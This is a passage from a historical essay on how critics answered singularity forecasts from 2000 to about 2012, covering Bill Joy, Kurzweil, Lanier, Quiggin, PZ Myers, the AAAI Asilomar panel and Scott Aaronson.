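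A history that collects only wrongly ridiculed ideas leaves out the ideas that failed and those that were wrongly admired. *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) mentions that Toumey also drew lessons for nanotechnology from cold fusion, the 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, which other laboratories could not reproduce. Many of Drexler's early associates belonged to the L5 Society, founded in 1975 to promote colonies in space, none of which has been built. Jones recalls Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs who published many results in molecular electronics in the best journals before it emerged that he had made up his data.

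The four movements in this section are not a representative sample either, since they were chosen because people wrote a lot about them. They are also not independent of one another. Minsky attacked neural networks and wrote the foreword to Drexler's book on nanotechnology. That book offered hope to cryonicists and to advocates of space colonies, and Bainbridge, the sociologist who studied the rocket societies, later helped to promote nanotechnology from inside the US government.

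A fair sample would have to be chosen using only what people could see at the time. A researcher might list every technological proposal that had an organised society behind it in, say, 1930 or 1975, working from directories and newspaper archives and ignoring what became of each one. The list would have to include proposals that experts welcomed, because otherwise the researcher could not tell whether ridicule goes with failure, success or neither. The researcher would also need to define dismissal and vindication beforehand and score each of a movement's claims separately. The spaceflight societies, for example, would get one score for reaching the moon and another for settling Mars. Some proposals would still have no result after fifty years, as cryonics has none after sixty, and counting them as failures would be as arbitrary as leaving them out.

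## The first wide audience: Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and their critics, 2000–2007

Bill Joy's April 2000 article in *Wired*, which worried nanotechnologists, also gave the singularity circle's ideas their first wide audience. Joy took his premises from Ray Kurzweil and found them frightening. Kurzweil replied that autumn, and in 2005 he published *The Singularity Is Near*, a 652-page book that newspapers reviewed and bloggers mocked. Some of those bloggers also argued against the book, and a few of their arguments were good.

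### A warning from the computer industry

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of Berkeley Unix, an important operating system on the early internet. As Joy (2000) recounted in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle arguing about whether robots could be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but someone he respected was telling him they were close. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that described a future in which people gained near-immortality by merging with machines. One passage described people depending on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. Joy did not learn until the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.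 Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy's own argument started from the fact that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If a machine copied itself every hour, and so did its copies, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day. Joy also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, which companies were producing for profit. A small group, or one person, might therefore cause what Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", by accident or on purpose.

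Joy did not believe in technical defences. Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared it would attack the biosphere itself. That left "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge. He cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that commercial laboratories would be much harder to inspect than weapons plants.

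Joy's argument about robots is his weakest. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010. Then a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000. The arithmetic is right, since a doubling every 18 months gives 20 doublings in 30 years, but molecular electronics did not mature within the decade as he expected. He inferred that so much computing power would lead to intelligent robots, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species. He gave little argument for either claim, and said himself that the software he worked on was fragile and showed no sign of thought. He was more interested in machines that multiply and crowd people out than in Good's intelligence explosion.

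### Why people listened to Joy

Futurists who had discussed these dangers for years were annoyed. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropian Max More argued that a scientist entering a controversial field should show that he has read the earlier work, and complained that Joy had not. Tihamer Toth-Fejel made a similar point in *Why the Future Needs Bill Joy*. People had already told Joy that his worries were "old hat", and he asked whether any of the earlier writing had reached the public.

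Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. *Brill's Content*, a magazine about the media, put Joy on its influence list for the year. Kilty (2000), who wrote a critical reply called *Bill Joy's Fears*, read the essay because of that list and was disappointed.

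In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) attributed the attention Joy's article received to Joy's credibility as a technologist. He compared it to the notice George Soros received for mildly criticizing capitalism, which would have been unremarkable from anyone but a famous speculator. Joy was chief scientist of Sun and had no obvious reason to want research stopped, so his warning was less predictable than a futurist's promises or the gloom of an opponent of technology. The article also drew attention because it appeared in *Wired*, which had celebrated the digital age for most of a decade.

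Joy's warning deserved extra weight because it went against his own interest, but only on the subjects he knew, computers and networks. On robots he relied on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he called himself a generalist. The public was hearing much the same forecast as before from a more respectable speaker. Kurzweil noticed this too. On panels he often defended Joy's claims about what was feasible, because the other speakers thought both men were wrong.

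### Could anyone apply the brakes?

The best-known reply came within weeks from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision for seeing the technology clearly but leaving out the society around it. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists had predicted an apocalypse. But protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed nuclear technology. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in early 1999, and a year later its makers were struggling with consumer boycotts.

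Brown and Duguid also thought futurists counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Nanotechnology had simulations but no route from them to a working device. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That description was fair in 2000 but is now badly out of date.

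Brown and Duguid's argument about society has lasted better, though it is closer to Joy's than it sounds. Protests, regulations and treaties are ways of relinquishing a technology. Brown and Duguid expected society to produce them once someone had raised the alarm, and they thanked Joy for raising it, while Joy thought people would have to organise them deliberately and soon. The nuclear example does not settle who was right, because much of the resistance followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which the world survived, and Joy feared that a runaway replicator would allow no second chance.

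Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted in *MIT's Dertouzos Replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. Joy wanted them to make such judgments in advance. Dertouzos added that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter.

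Kurzweil accepted the dangers but thought the proposed remedy was too broad. He argued that miniaturisation was going on everywhere, so a government could not cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project. A ban, he said, would deprive patients of cures and leave the work to people who ignored the law. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight guideline against building replicators that can survive in a natural environment. Under another proposal, replicators would need instructions from a secure central computer to copy themselves.

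Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a reassuring example, saying the damage they did was worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. But that figure is an average over many small losses, and Joy was worried about a single enormous one. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill them.

### Lanier and the trouble with software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disagreed with both men. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and attributed to many of his friends. Four were philosophical, including the beliefs that people are only patterns of information and that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity. The fifth was that Moore's law would make software better as well as faster, and the sixth was that computers would soon overwhelm both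 people and matter, perhaps around 2020. *Wired* printed the essay that December, and a reading group was still discussing it in 2007, according to the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

Lanier's best argument was against the fifth belief. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new one, though faster in every way, needed all night. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. If the number of steps rises with the square of the amount of data, doubling both the data and the processor speed doubles the time the job takes. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks, and large programs accumulated old code that broke when anyone changed it. If hardware kept improving and software did not, Lanier expected "a planet of helpdesks".

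Lanier saw no evidence that people could write the software a machine would need to start improving itself, and he did not think software would evolve that ability on its own. In his experience, things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to become owls. He mocked the idea that a neural network might simply grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight. Growing neural networks is roughly how AI did improve after 2012, although it took new ideas as well as hardware.

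Lanier also criticized the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. He argued that the judge might fail because the machine has become smarter or because the person has become stupider. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need in order to raise the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them.

In the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, a contributor to a nanotechnology news site gave an admittedly uncharitable summary of the manifesto: "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". Kurzweil replied more politely in *One Half an Argument*, on the website Edge, and agreed with Lanier on at least one of the six points, that subjective experience is real and important. On software, he answered in the 2005 book that engineers could copy the design of an intelligent machine from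 the brain instead of having to invent it.

### Kurzweil's law and its dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that each method of computing follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. As one method nears its limit, the pressure to find another grows, and the successive S-curves together form a nearly smooth exponential curve. Computing had already passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected progress in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and thought carbon nanotubes would probably replace them. He also thought the doubling time was shrinking, because a growing industry has more money to spend on research.

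Kurzweil wrote in his answer to Joy that the rate of technical change doubled about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. One way to reach that figure is to assume that the first decade runs at twice the pace of 2000 and the second at four times. The first then gives 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. If the pace instead rises smoothly from its level in 2000, the total is nearer 15,000. Both calculations depend on a year's worth of progress being a definite quantity, and critics could reasonably ask how it was defined.

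The book gave dates:

| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A supercomputer has the computing capacity of a human brain |
| About 2020 | That capacity costs $1,000 |
| Mid-2020s | Brain scanning has led to an effective model of human intelligence |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test |
| Early 2030s | Machines have more computing capacity than all living human brains |
| 2045 | The singularity |

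Kurzweil assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Nobody knew the true figure, but even a large error would change his hardware dates fairly little. If the brain needs a thousand times as much, computers reach that level ten doublings later, which takes only ten years at one doubling a year. His date for understanding the brain could be off by much more, because no curve shows how fast insight accumulates.

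### Reviewers and ponies

Newspaper reviewers were mostly entertained. Janet Maslin wrote in the *New York Times* that the book was "startling in scope and bravado" but that much of the thinking was "pie in the sky", and she noted that Kurzweil dwelt more on good outcomes than on risks. In the *Boston Globe*, the novelist Anthony Doerr called it "surprisingly elaborate, smart, and persuasive". Alex Beam reported in the same paper that people greeted singularitarians with "hooting skepticism". The physicist Paul Davies, in *Nature*, thought the book was great fun and advised readers to take it with a huge dose of salt. *The Australian* headlined its 2005 review "Singularly fanciful", and a blogger answered the review point by point.

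Bloggers were ruder. In 2005, Daniel Davies of Crooked Timber, a group blog popular with academics, wrote *Any Sufficiently Advanced Punditry Is Indistinguishable from Bollocks*, a title adapted from Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic. He built on a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen. If a thinker's importance is the value of what he promises multiplied by the probability that he is right, then anyone can become the most important thinker in the world by promising enough. Davies therefore predicted everything Kurzweil had, plus a "super technonanopony" for everyone.

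Davies called this mainly a cheap shot, but his serious point was that calculations of expected value need a probability, and for some forecasts nobody has a meaningful one. A reader objected to the joke because a bigger promise is usually less likely to come true. If adding the pony doubles the value of Kurzweil's prediction but makes it ten times less probable, the expected value falls to a fifth of the original.

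The economist John Quiggin, another Crooked Timber contributor, wrote in *The Singularity and the Knife-Edge* (2005) that he had been too busy thinking about his magic pony to review the book properly. In the comments, one reader called Kurzweil "clearly insane" and asked why *New Scientist* had given him that week's cover story. Another proposed "keybollocks" as a name for all talk of the singularity. In his full review, *Singularity Draft Review* (2005), Quiggin reported that a small group supported Kurzweil passionately and a much larger one derided him. He found the derision strongest on blogs, where he would have expected more sympathy.

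### Would the curve continue?

The same readers also argued about hardware. One observed that Intel's fastest processor in late 2004 ran only about a quarter faster than the best of two years earlier. Another, who had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years, said the speed of the actual work had doubled about once a decade. A third cited Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If those parts take up a tenth of the original time, the job can never run more than ten times faster, however good the processor. All three observations are compatible with Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors, but they count against Kurzweil's habit of treating it as a measure of what computers can do.

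Quiggin noted that at the current rate transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years, and that industry plans covered perhaps another hundredfold improvement. Tyler Emerson, who ran the Singularity Institute, replied in the comments that Kurzweil had dealt with this at length. He said the trend had lasted a century and survived four changes of technology, and that the physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Another reader answered that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Lloyd's figure shows that further improvement is physically possible, but not that engineers will achieve it. Emerson conceded that such trends were a poor way to date the singularity. He asked for "rigorous rather than derisive analysis" and got a fair amount of it for a blog discussion.

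The forecaster Theodore Modis put the objection mathematically, arguing that real growth follows an S-curve and never a pure exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart early on. On the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, even though it can only increase another hundredfold. Kurzweil already accepted that each method of computing follows an S-curve, so they disagreed about whether there would always be a next method. The four successful changes of method so far were encouraging but a small sample.

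### Six weeks by ship

Quiggin argued that people who worked with computers felt they were living through unprecedented change, but that progress outside that narrow sector had become very slow. He could download many books in minutes, yet he lived in Australia and had waited six weeks for his copy of this one, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book by steamship. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, he wrote, and nothing recent in biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill. One reader objected that the delay was not a failure of technology, because a contract with a local publisher would have got him the book sooner.

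According to Quiggin, advocates replied that the old limits would stop mattering, since nobody would care about slow cars if people could upload their minds and travel at the speed of light. This reply is circular because it assumes the forecast it is meant to defend. Slow cars are evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technology in general accelerates, but not against Good's hypothesis, because an intelligence explosion could begin in computing alone.

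Quiggin then asked what very cheap computing would do to the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price halves every two years, falling to about a thousandth of its starting level after 20 years. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending on computing grows 32-fold and takes up more and more of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending shrinks to 1/32 of its starting level, computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Only a value very close to 1 keeps growth near its usual 3% a year, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was slightly above 1.

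Quiggin concluded that the singularity was still best considered science fiction, but unlike most critics he would not rule out an extraordinary boom. He wrote that even a small chance of one was worth planning for. He credited Davies with this point, although Davies had offered the reasoning as an example of how applying expected value to wild forecasts goes wrong. Quiggin reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity Review Repost*, writing that he saw little need to change it, and again in October 2026 as *The Singularity Has Been Postponed*.

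### Politics left out

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, criticized the movement on his blog for what he called its "superlative" way of talking. He thought superlative futurists inflated practical matters such as medicine, manufacturing and computer security into immortality, limitless abundance and superintelligence. This, he said, distracted people from discussing who would pay for new technologies, who would benefit and who would decide, questions he wanted the people affected to settle democratically. He did not object to debating existential risks, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin, but he thought that talk of them had begun to resemble the politics of the war on terror and might be used to justify more police power.

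Kurzweil's book offered little on this subject. The main protection he proposed against dangerous AI was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. He argued that machines embedded in society would reflect society's values, which left open Carrico's question of whose values those would be.

Carrico mixed these arguments with a good deal of abuse. He called the singularitarians a "Robot Cult" and refused to discuss dates until they could say what they meant by intelligence. In late 2007 a commenter who signed as Utilitarian set out Carrico's views in ten points and answered each. The commenter agreed that immortality was a foolish promise, that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected politics and that some AI entrepreneurs made ridiculous claims. But the commenter suspected that Carrico objected partly because the futurists did not share his politics, and added that a resemblance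 to religion did not excuse anyone from examining the substance of their ideas.

Utilitarian also asked what number "extremely, extremely" dubious meant. Another critic on the thread replied that a number would only give false precision, and Carrico put the chance of the scenarios close to zero. Utilitarian proposed a professional survey of AI researchers, like those of climate scientists on global warming, and offered to help pay for it.

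## Scientists and science bloggers answer, 2008–2012

When Kurzweil's book came out, most of the people who argued about it were reviewers, economists and programmers. Starting in 2008, scientists in the fields he relied on responded, including several neuroscientists, a developmental biologist and a committee of leading AI researchers. Many were as annoyed with journalists as with Kurzweil, because magazines and newspapers had started to treat his forecasts with respect.

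### An engineering magazine's special report

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine sent to members of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, its editor, Glenn Zorpette, complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He wrote that editors lose some self-respect when they run a story about UFOs but not when they run one about the singularity, because the people making the claims have impressive careers, though usually outside neuroscience and biology. Zorpette's first reason for rejecting Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely was "Because we all know it's wrong", which is not an argument. His better reason was that believers chose dates for the singularity early enough to save themselves. This is a fair reason to suspect bias,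 although the dates could still be correct.

Zorpette mostly invited contributors who had not taken a public position. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) lists Robin Hanson on what cheap machine workers would do to the economy, Richard Jones on the physics of medical nanorobots, and a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". Vernor Vinge wrote the final piece.

John Horgan, a science journalist who became one of the idea's most persistent critics, asked neuroscientists what they thought of it. In his essay, abridged with others in *The Singularity* (2008), Eric Kandel of Columbia University said no one had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research called an imminent singularity science fiction, and the British neurobiologist Steven Rose called claims that minds could soon be uploaded "pretty much crap".

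Horgan also went through the hardware estimate. A quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten signals a second, perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, the figure Kurzweil used. Rose suspected that the brain also computes through genes and hormones, so the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. Even an increase that large would delay Kurzweil's hardware dates by only a decade or two, so the neuroscientists' stronger objection was that nobody knew how the brain stores a memory.

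Several contributors thought conscious or intelligent machines would come eventually. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce the rules that govern a brain. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought a machine would one day be conscious, and suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely. No program could do this well in 2008. AI systems now do it routinely, but few people take that as proof of consciousness.

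Much of the report concerned uploading and consciousness, which are not part of Good's hypothesis. An intelligence explosion needs a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it feels anything. *Singular Simplicity*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), came closer to the common core by attacking the habit of extending exponential curves to their logical conclusion. He thought the story was so bold that people forgot to disbelieve it.

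The physicist Stephen Hsu, commenting on the report in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), was confident that no singularity would happen in his lifetime. He cited an argument by Eric Baum, a physicist who had turned to computing, that evolution packed an enormous amount of information into our genes and brains, and that AI would somehow have to repeat that work. Even a crude estimate of the computation used by evolution made the prospects look poor.

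### Friendly coverage and a backlash

The British software executive David Wood (2008) wrote *The Singularity will go mainstream* on October 26, 2008, the day after the Singularity Institute's annual summit in San Jose. He predicted that people would soon be unable to dismiss the idea as freakish, and he thought that in a few years readers would reject business plans that had no section on the singularity. He treated whether the singularity would happen as a separate question. The summit's speakers had impressed him, especially Intel's chief technology officer, who expected Moore's law to last until at least 2020, and Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who hoped to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018.

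Horgan spoke at the same summit and listed fields where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that a technology does once it becomes an information science, and that medicine was becoming one. This answer is hard to disprove, because a believer can always say that a field that stays flat has not become an information science yet.

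Wood was right about the direction but much too early. Business plans of 2012 had no section on the singularity, and governments took well over a decade to discuss it openly. Attention did grow quickly. The Forbes reporter Courtney Boyd Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, counted more than 800 people at the 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. That June, *The Singularity backlash* (2009), a blog post by someone who thought Kurzweil's version of the singularity improbable, had already noted that hostile articles and comment threads were multiplying as Kurzweil became better known. *Newsweek* had asked whether the singularity was "just one man's midlife crisis writ large". The blogger wished critics would examine the definition of the singularity rather than the hardware forecasts, which were fairly safe.

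In June 2010 the *New York Times* ran a long article by Ashlee Vance on the front of its Sunday business section about Kurzweil and Singularity University, the school he had started with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at a NASA research centre. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called the article "fairly respectful" and repeated Diamandis's remark that he aimed to live 700 years. Writing for the school, Salim Ismael (2010), in *The New York Times explained*, found the article accurate but too narrow. A blogger at The New Atlantis found it "pretty credulous and uninformative", but reported that people at a futurist conference at Harvard kept excitedly mentioning it simply because it was in the *Times*.

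Horgan replied in *Singularity Schtick*, on *Scientific American*'s blog network, calling Vance's article an "enormous puff piece" and the movement a cult. He thought Vance had implied that the singularity deserved to be taken seriously because accomplished people believed in it. He replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He also thought that the physicist Jonathan Huebner, one of the sceptics in Vance's article, sounded as kooky as Kurzweil. Huebner held that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how you measure it.

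Horgan's evidence came from medicine, some of it from other articles in the same newspaper. Ten years after scientists announced a draft of the human genome, patients had seen few of the promised benefits, and targeted cancer drugs and Alzheimer's treatments had repeatedly failed. This is good evidence against Kurzweil's expectation that medicine would keep him alive until the singularity, but it has little to do with whether machines could improve their own design. Horgan ended by wondering whether Kurzweil believed his own claims or was only selling books and supplements, but he offered no evidence that Kurzweil was insincere.

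The science writer Carl Zimmer went to the 2009 summit as a sceptic and then visited laboratories. He reported in *Can You Live Forever?* that none of the researchers he visited took Kurzweil's own vision seriously, but they did not laugh at his questions. Martha Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought some people were "way too quick to pooh-pooh the idea". Zimmer also checked some of Kurzweil's old forecasts. Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and one beat the champion in 1997. His 1999 prediction that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009 did not come true. Zimmer concluded that understanding does not grow as fast as the power of scientific tools. By October 2009 scientists had sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, but New Yorkers facing swine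 flu could still only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

*Time* went further than the *Times* had. Its cover for February 21, 2011 read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and its contents page told readers that humans and machines would soon merge. Lev Grossman, who wrote the article, admitted that the idea set off an "intellectual gag reflex", but called it "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* judged the cover the most mainstream endorsement yet in the popular media. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* joked that a topic on the cover of *Time* was either mainstream or past its best. By then many people had heard of the singularity, but the scientists' replies show that it was far from widely believed.

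### A million lines of code

The angriest of these exchanges began with a press report of Kurzweil's talk at the August 2010 summit. According to the report, he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2020, and thought a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. He based the second figure on the size of the human genome:

1. The genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
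2. Much of it is repetitive, and lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this is a million lines of code, far less than in the operating systems of the time.

PZ Myers was a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, and a popular, combative blogger. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which Gizmodo reprinted, he called Kurzweil "just another Deepak Chopra for the computer science cognoscenti" and attacked the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He wrote that it instead contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional rules for using them. The brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and each cell's behavior depends on its history. In computing terms, Myers said,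 the genome is the data and development is the program.

Myers gave the example of RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. The 12-byte figure is a little unfair to Kurzweil, since the genome compresses so well mainly because of long repetitive stretches outside the genes, but the point about experiments does not depend on it. Myers predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the easier problem of predicting a protein's shape that year.

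Kurzweil replied that the reporter had got him wrong. He had said two decades, not one, and he expected scientists to learn the brain's basic principles by studying the brain. He had brought up the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the amount of information in the genome limits how much the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times.

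In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers said he had never cared about the date. He objected that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning, so he learned nothing from the word "exponential". A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, he noted, but it will not be a million dollars in 20 years. At 3% interest it will be worth just under two cents. To reach a million dollars, it would have to double every nine months. Both kinds of growth are exponential, and without a starting point and a rate, nobody can tell which one progress in brain science resembles.

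Myers also rejected the argument from information. He argued that when a small amount of information starts a process and later events keep adding more, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. You cannot work out how much information is in Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel chip, and a perfect copy of the chip would not come with the game *Halo: Reach*.

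Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist who wrote a sceptical blog, judged the dispute in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He agreed with Kurzweil that computer models of the brain were making progress and that some technologies improve exponentially, as genome sequencing had when it started slowly and finished early. But Novella wrote that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, while in other fields each gain is much harder than the one before. Speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, had run into diminishing returns.

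Novella imagined a case in which each 1% improvement is ten times as hard as the last. If the available tools double in power every year, they take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so improvements would arrive at a constant rate of only one every 3.3 years, even though the tools improve exponentially.

Novella sided with Myers on development. He wrote that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need language. In his view, the repeated modules were not simple repeats, since each had its own connections. He thought that Myers was too harsh, but also that Kurzweil did not understand brain development and should have talked to some neuroscientists.

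Kurzweil was right that reports had misstated what he said about the date and the role of the genome, and Myers should have checked before calling him a kook. Kurzweil was also right that a newborn cannot inherit more from its DNA than the DNA contains. But Myers won the larger argument, because a short description can be extremely hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would work does not help anyone choose it. Even the right file would be useless without a simulation of the cell chemistry that reads it.

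But the *Halo* comparison helps Kurzweil more than Myers intended. A chip's software comes from outside, and so does much of what a child's brain learns. So a fairly simple machine that learns from a great deal of experience was still possible, and nothing Myers wrote about proteins was evidence against it.

### The AI researchers' panel

At the end of 2007, a commenter on Dale Carrico's blog proposed asking AI researchers what they thought. In 2008 their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel had 25 members, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of email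 and phone calls, most of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. But they stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on research that was moving very fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgent issue was now the public's interest, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and its forthcoming film as examples.

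Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that there was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention back to problems researchers could act on sooner. Other subgroups discussed some of these problems, such as malicious software that learns about its victims and machines that falsely appear to have feelings.

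The same report also makes recommendations that a worried reader would have welcomed. Panelists thought it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different versions were.

The panel's doubts deserved weight because its members knew the state of the field better than almost anyone else. But the interim report gives no vote, probabilities or dates, so a reader cannot tell whether the members thought an intelligence explosion impossible or merely remote. It also omits the explanation that the group wanted to share with the public. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to think an explosion is not near, but not that it will never happen. The panel advised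 colleagues to reassure outsiders before anyone had done the technical work on how likely an explosion was, and that work should have come first.

The reassurance did not make it into the headlines. On July 25, 2009, the month before the chairs issued their interim report, the *New York Times* ran its story about the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *New Scientist* followed two days later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

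### Aaronson and Szabo

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, had learned AI from Selman at Cornell. In about 2008 he read Kurzweil's book and explained in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, why he did not spend his life worrying about the singularity. He agreed with Kurzweil that death is bad, that overcoming nature is fine and that a sufficiently witty machine should have rights, but he did not share Kurzweil's optimism. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional hiccups, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories against a backdrop of malice, stupidity, and greed".

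His main reason came from his own field, where people can state a problem precisely and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that someone must answer first, and to refuse to estimate how long the hard one will take. He also thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. Since some clever people were already thinking about the singularity, he saw less need to join them. Forced to guess, he put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

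Another of Aaronson's reasons was the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If 100 trillion people will ever be born, we are among the first tenth of 1%, which would be a surprising coincidence, whereas our position would be ordinary if humanity died out soon. Aaronson knew of the objections to this argument and the replies to them, and he took from it only a vague check on his optimism.

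Aaronson had most trouble with the idea that future minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other one, given enough time and memory. If people are also above that threshold, we could follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it thought 10,000 times as fast as we do, but we would need 27 years to follow what it worked out in a day. The argument is therefore a limited objection to Vinge's version of the singularity.

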